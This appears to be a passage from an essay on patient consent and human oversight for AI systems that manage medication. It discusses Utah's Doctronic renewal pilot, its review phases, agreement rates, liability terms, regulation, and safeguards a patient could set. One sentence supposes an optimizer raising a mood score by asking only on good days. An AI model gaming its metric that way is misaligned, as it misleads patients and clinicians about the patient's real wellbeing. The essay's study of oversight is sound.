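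Suppose one plan gives Marta an expected 26 more years with mild nausea, and another gives her 25 without it. Software set to maximise lifespan would choose the first. If Marta values a year with nausea at less than 96% of a year without it, she is better off with the second plan. Her actual score is an even cruder measure because it includes neither lifespan nor nausea.

Ezio Di Nucci replied to McDougall that same year, arguing that advice is different from a decision. A doctor and patient can read a ranking and choose the second option. This is a good defence of Watson, but it weakens as software gains control. Once Marta's manager can change a dose without approval, its ranking is the decision unless she intervenes.

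McDougall proposed designing software that takes the patient's values as an input. Marta could state how much nausea she would accept for an extra year of life. Such answers are rough and change over time, but they are better than having a programmer give nausea a weight of zero.

David Shaywitz, a physician who writes about health technology, has objected that this approach reduces health to metrics. Seeing friends, having a purpose and enjoying dinner matter to health in the ordinary sense, and a wristband measures none of them well. A designer can add a daily question about mood, but an optimizer might then raise that score by asking only on good days. Johnson could fairly reply that ignoring blood pressure doesn't make people's lives richer. Measurement does little harm if Marta can still decide that a holiday is worth a worse score.

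A person may also lose the skill or the will to withdraw. The best evidence on loss of skill comes from doctors. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopy. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The comparison wasn't randomised, so other changes may explain some of the drop. But the drop is a reason to worry about a safeguard that relies on Marta's doctor to take over after years of approving the software's choices.

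Johnson's history is somewhat reassuring. He took rapamycin, a drug that suppresses the immune system and extends the lives of mice, for almost five years. He stopped in September 2024 after side effects including skin infections, raised blood glucose and a faster resting heart rate. Close measurement helped him notice, and he was willing to reverse a decision he had defended in public. But he had a medical team to advise him, which most users of a health app would not have.

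### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah offers the closest legal example of delegated control over drugs. In January 2026 it began the first state-approved programme in the US to let an AI system take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Users of the system, which comes from the company Doctronic, prove their identity and photograph a pill bottle or label. The software checks a pharmacy database, asks about side effects, other drugs and new illnesses, and then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the user to a doctor.

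The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) lists 192 drugs that the system may renew, including statins, antidepressants and blood thinners. The system may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances such as opioids, so it has much less power than Marta's manager would. It also has no health score to raise.

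The contract sets out three phases of review. Doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. After that, they check 5 to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which the company would check only 10% of cases. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that wants the pilot suspended, objects that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The early phases also can't rule out uncommon harms. If none of the first 250 patients was seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1.2%.

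Before the system discusses a renewal, the contract requires it to tell the user four things:

- the company's name and contact details
- that the user is interacting with generative AI
- how the company will use and share the user's data
- how to complain to the state

Users must acknowledge these disclosures, and Doctronic's plan also lets them ask for a doctor at any point. As informed consent, the four required items cover data use quite well but hardly address medical risk. They don't include how often the AI is wrong, what medical records it can't see, or what might happen if it renews a drug that has become unsafe.

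Press accounts of the first five months of Utah's AI prescribing pilot give Doctronic's agreement rate with doctors as either 91% or 97%, and both figures come from the state's data sheet. According to the sheet, as quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed 91% of the time and otherwise wanted more information. Fierce Healthcare explains that a second doctor then reviewed the disputed cases, and that at least one of the two doctors approved in 97% of cases.

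For every 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 renewals. The first doctor would approve about 655 of them and a second doctor about 43 more, leaving 22 that neither would approve. The AI would refer the remaining 280 requests to doctors, who would consider about 87 of the referrals overcautious.

The 91% figure is more informative because a second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had not approved, which could only raise the agreement rate. The second review would have been fairer if it had also included a sample of the approved cases. But doctors often disagree with each other, and the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed among themselves. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and the sample was small, so the state has since begun an independent evaluation.

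Utah set a stricter test for its second pilot, in which the company Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement with doctors on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic would fail this test with either of its agreement figures if the state counted agreement the same way.

Agreement with doctors is also a proxy. The contract's benchmarks for the three phases cover approval rates, agreement, requests for a human, customer satisfaction and speed, but not whether patients stay healthy. Doctronic must report any harm it learns about, and it promises a yearly review of clinical outcomes. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that the office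 did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

A pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient collected, but not the patient's kidney function or latest diagnosis. *Policy Memorandum* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) considers requiring access to the full medical record but recommends only encouraging it, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no regular doctor. The memo also argues that covering doctors often renew prescriptions with little individual review, and cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their drugs as prescribed. These are good reasons to compare the AI with ordinary rather than ideal care. But the memo concedes that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats.

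The original list of drugs included flecainide, one of the drugs that raised the death rate in CAST. Doctors still prescribe flecainide to people with certain rhythm disorders and otherwise healthy hearts, but it can be dangerous for someone who has had a heart attack since the last prescription. In May the state proposed removing flecainide from the list. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that by July the list no longer included a drug for irregular heartbeats, presumably flecainide. For some blood thinners, the state proposed questions about bleeding before every renewal, a visit to a doctor after about 90 days, and a doctor's review twice a year after that.

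The contract doesn't take away an injured patient's right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot, and the state's later slides list updated liability terms among the improvements. Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that explicitly covers its AI, according to Medical Economics (2026). A patient who clicked "agree" in January could have accepted terms that the state considered inconsistent with the pilot.

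Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises the objections that health law scholar Michelle Mello raised in JAMA Health Forum in March 2026: the evidence before launch was limited, responsibility for errors was unclear, and nobody had planned an independent evaluation. Automating renewals could also remove a reason for doctors to see patients and check for other problems. Utah has since acted on the points about evaluation and liability, and its slides list Mello as a member of its advisory group. The loss of contact with doctors is harder to fix, because avoiding a visit is much of the system's appeal.

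The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused. In its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed to Doctronic's monthly reports and its own power to change or cancel the programme. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

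Mello also warned about "scope creep", in which a system's powers grow after people have accepted it. In October 2026 Utah added three pilots, for acne prescriptions, refills and pelvic floor therapy care plans (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Nolla Health's acne system can write a patient's first prescription, subject to three stages of review by doctors (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the new pilots could eventually provide drugs and care plans without human review.

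The state approved these systems separately, and *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that it brought in outside evaluators. This differs somewhat from Mello's fear that one product would change without fresh scrutiny. Still, Utah moved from renewing prescriptions to starting them in only nine months.

### The rules that apply now

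How US law treats health software depends heavily on what the software does and who receives its advice. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on wellness products and on software that supports medical decisions. The agency doesn't regulate low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle, and the revision extended this approach to some wearables that estimate readings such as blood pressure without piercing the skin. These products must not claim to diagnose or treat disease. An app that showed Marta her heart rate and suggested a walk would probably qualify.

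Software that recommends a drug change to Marta's doctor can also be exempt from regulation as a medical device, if the doctor can see the reasons and judge them independently. The exemption doesn't cover software that gives the same advice directly to Marta. A manager that changed her drugs itself would be even further outside the exemption, and would also conflict with state laws that let only licensed professionals prescribe. Utah can waive its own laws but not federal ones. Doctronic regards its system as part of medical practice, which states regulate, and its executives wouldn't tell Perrone whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The FDA told him it had not authorised any AI chatbot.

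Marta would have more explicit rights in Europe. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts software from making decisions alone that significantly affect a person. When such a decision uses health data, it generally needs the person's explicit consent or a specific basis in law. If the company relies on consent, Marta can demand that a human review the decision, and she must be able to withdraw her consent as easily as she gave it. These restrictions may still apply when a doctor signs off on the decision. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply if a doctor approved everything Marta's manager recommended.

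The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which would include most medical software that guides treatment. Whoever supervises the system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it safely. The requirement was due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone it until 2 August 2028. The European Commission has separately proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements, so this one may not apply directly to them even then.

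A new EU law on defective products takes effect sooner. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A company can be liable for a defect it introduces through an update, and it can't use its terms of service to limit what it owes an injured person. A $200 cap like Doctronic's would not protect a company from such a claim.

### What Marta could agree to

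Before the manager changes any drug to raise her score, Marta and her doctor could settle the five agreements separately.

| Agreement | What Marta needs to know | A limit she could set |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The score counts three readings and ignores how she feels and how long she lives | Treat HbA1c only down to 7%, and reverse any change that makes her feel worse |
| Permitted actions | The name, dose range, side effects and trial evidence for each drug | A statin and metformin only, with one change at a time and no drugs to slow her heart |
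| Software changes | What each update alters and how the company tested it | Automatic repairs, but no new drug or target without her permission |
| Data use | Who sees her readings and whether the company trains software on them | Use for her own care only |
| Leaving | Which drugs are unsafe to stop suddenly and who takes over | One message freezes all doses and alerts her doctor |

These limits would cap her score at 82 out of 100. Her score is now 44, and lowering her LDL to 70 would add 34 points and lowering her HbA1c to 7% would add 4. She would forgo the 10 points for lowering her HbA1c further and the 8 for slowing her heart rate. The evidence that using drugs to earn points would help her is weakest for these 18, so she loses little by refusing them. A company that advertised its users' average score would still have a reason to discourage such limits.

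There is good evidence for the statin, but Marta should also be told plainly that no trial has shown that letting software raise this score helps people live longer. She can consent to that uncertainty, as people do when they join a trial, but only if she knows about it.

A patient's agreement to let an AI manage her health wouldn't excuse careless design. If she accepts the known risk of muscle pain from a statin, she hasn't accepted a dose ten times too high because of a software error. Her doctor would also remain responsible for refusing a clearly unsafe plan, even if she had asked for it.

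### Is an N-of-1 protocol a good model?

An N-of-1 protocol solves much of the authorisation problem. Marta doesn't know whether she will take the drug or the placebo in any given fortnight, but her consent is still specific because she knows both possibilities, the dose, the outcome being measured, the end date and the reasons for stopping early. US rules for research on people also call for researchers, where appropriate, to tell participants how to withdraw safely and to share new findings that might change their minds. An AI health manager could adopt all of these practices.

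The comparison with a trial fails if the manager can add treatments as it goes. A trial has a fixed list of treatments and a set end date, while a manager might run for decades and reach combinations that nobody considered at the start. The manager also keeps changing treatment to improve a measurement, whereas a trial measures an outcome to answer a question. Even a perfect protocol can't disclose a risk that nobody has discovered. Patients in CAST could not have learned from the trial's protocol that the drugs would kill some of them.

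A practical compromise would be to run the manager as a series of short protocols. Each might last 12 weeks, name one permitted change and expire unless Marta renewed it. The treatment wouldn't have to be hidden, as it is in a placebo trial, so the software would notify her before it acted and give her a day to refuse. Proven treatments such as the statin could continue after a protocol expired. She would make about four decisions a year instead of 52, each about a drug that she and her doctor could name.
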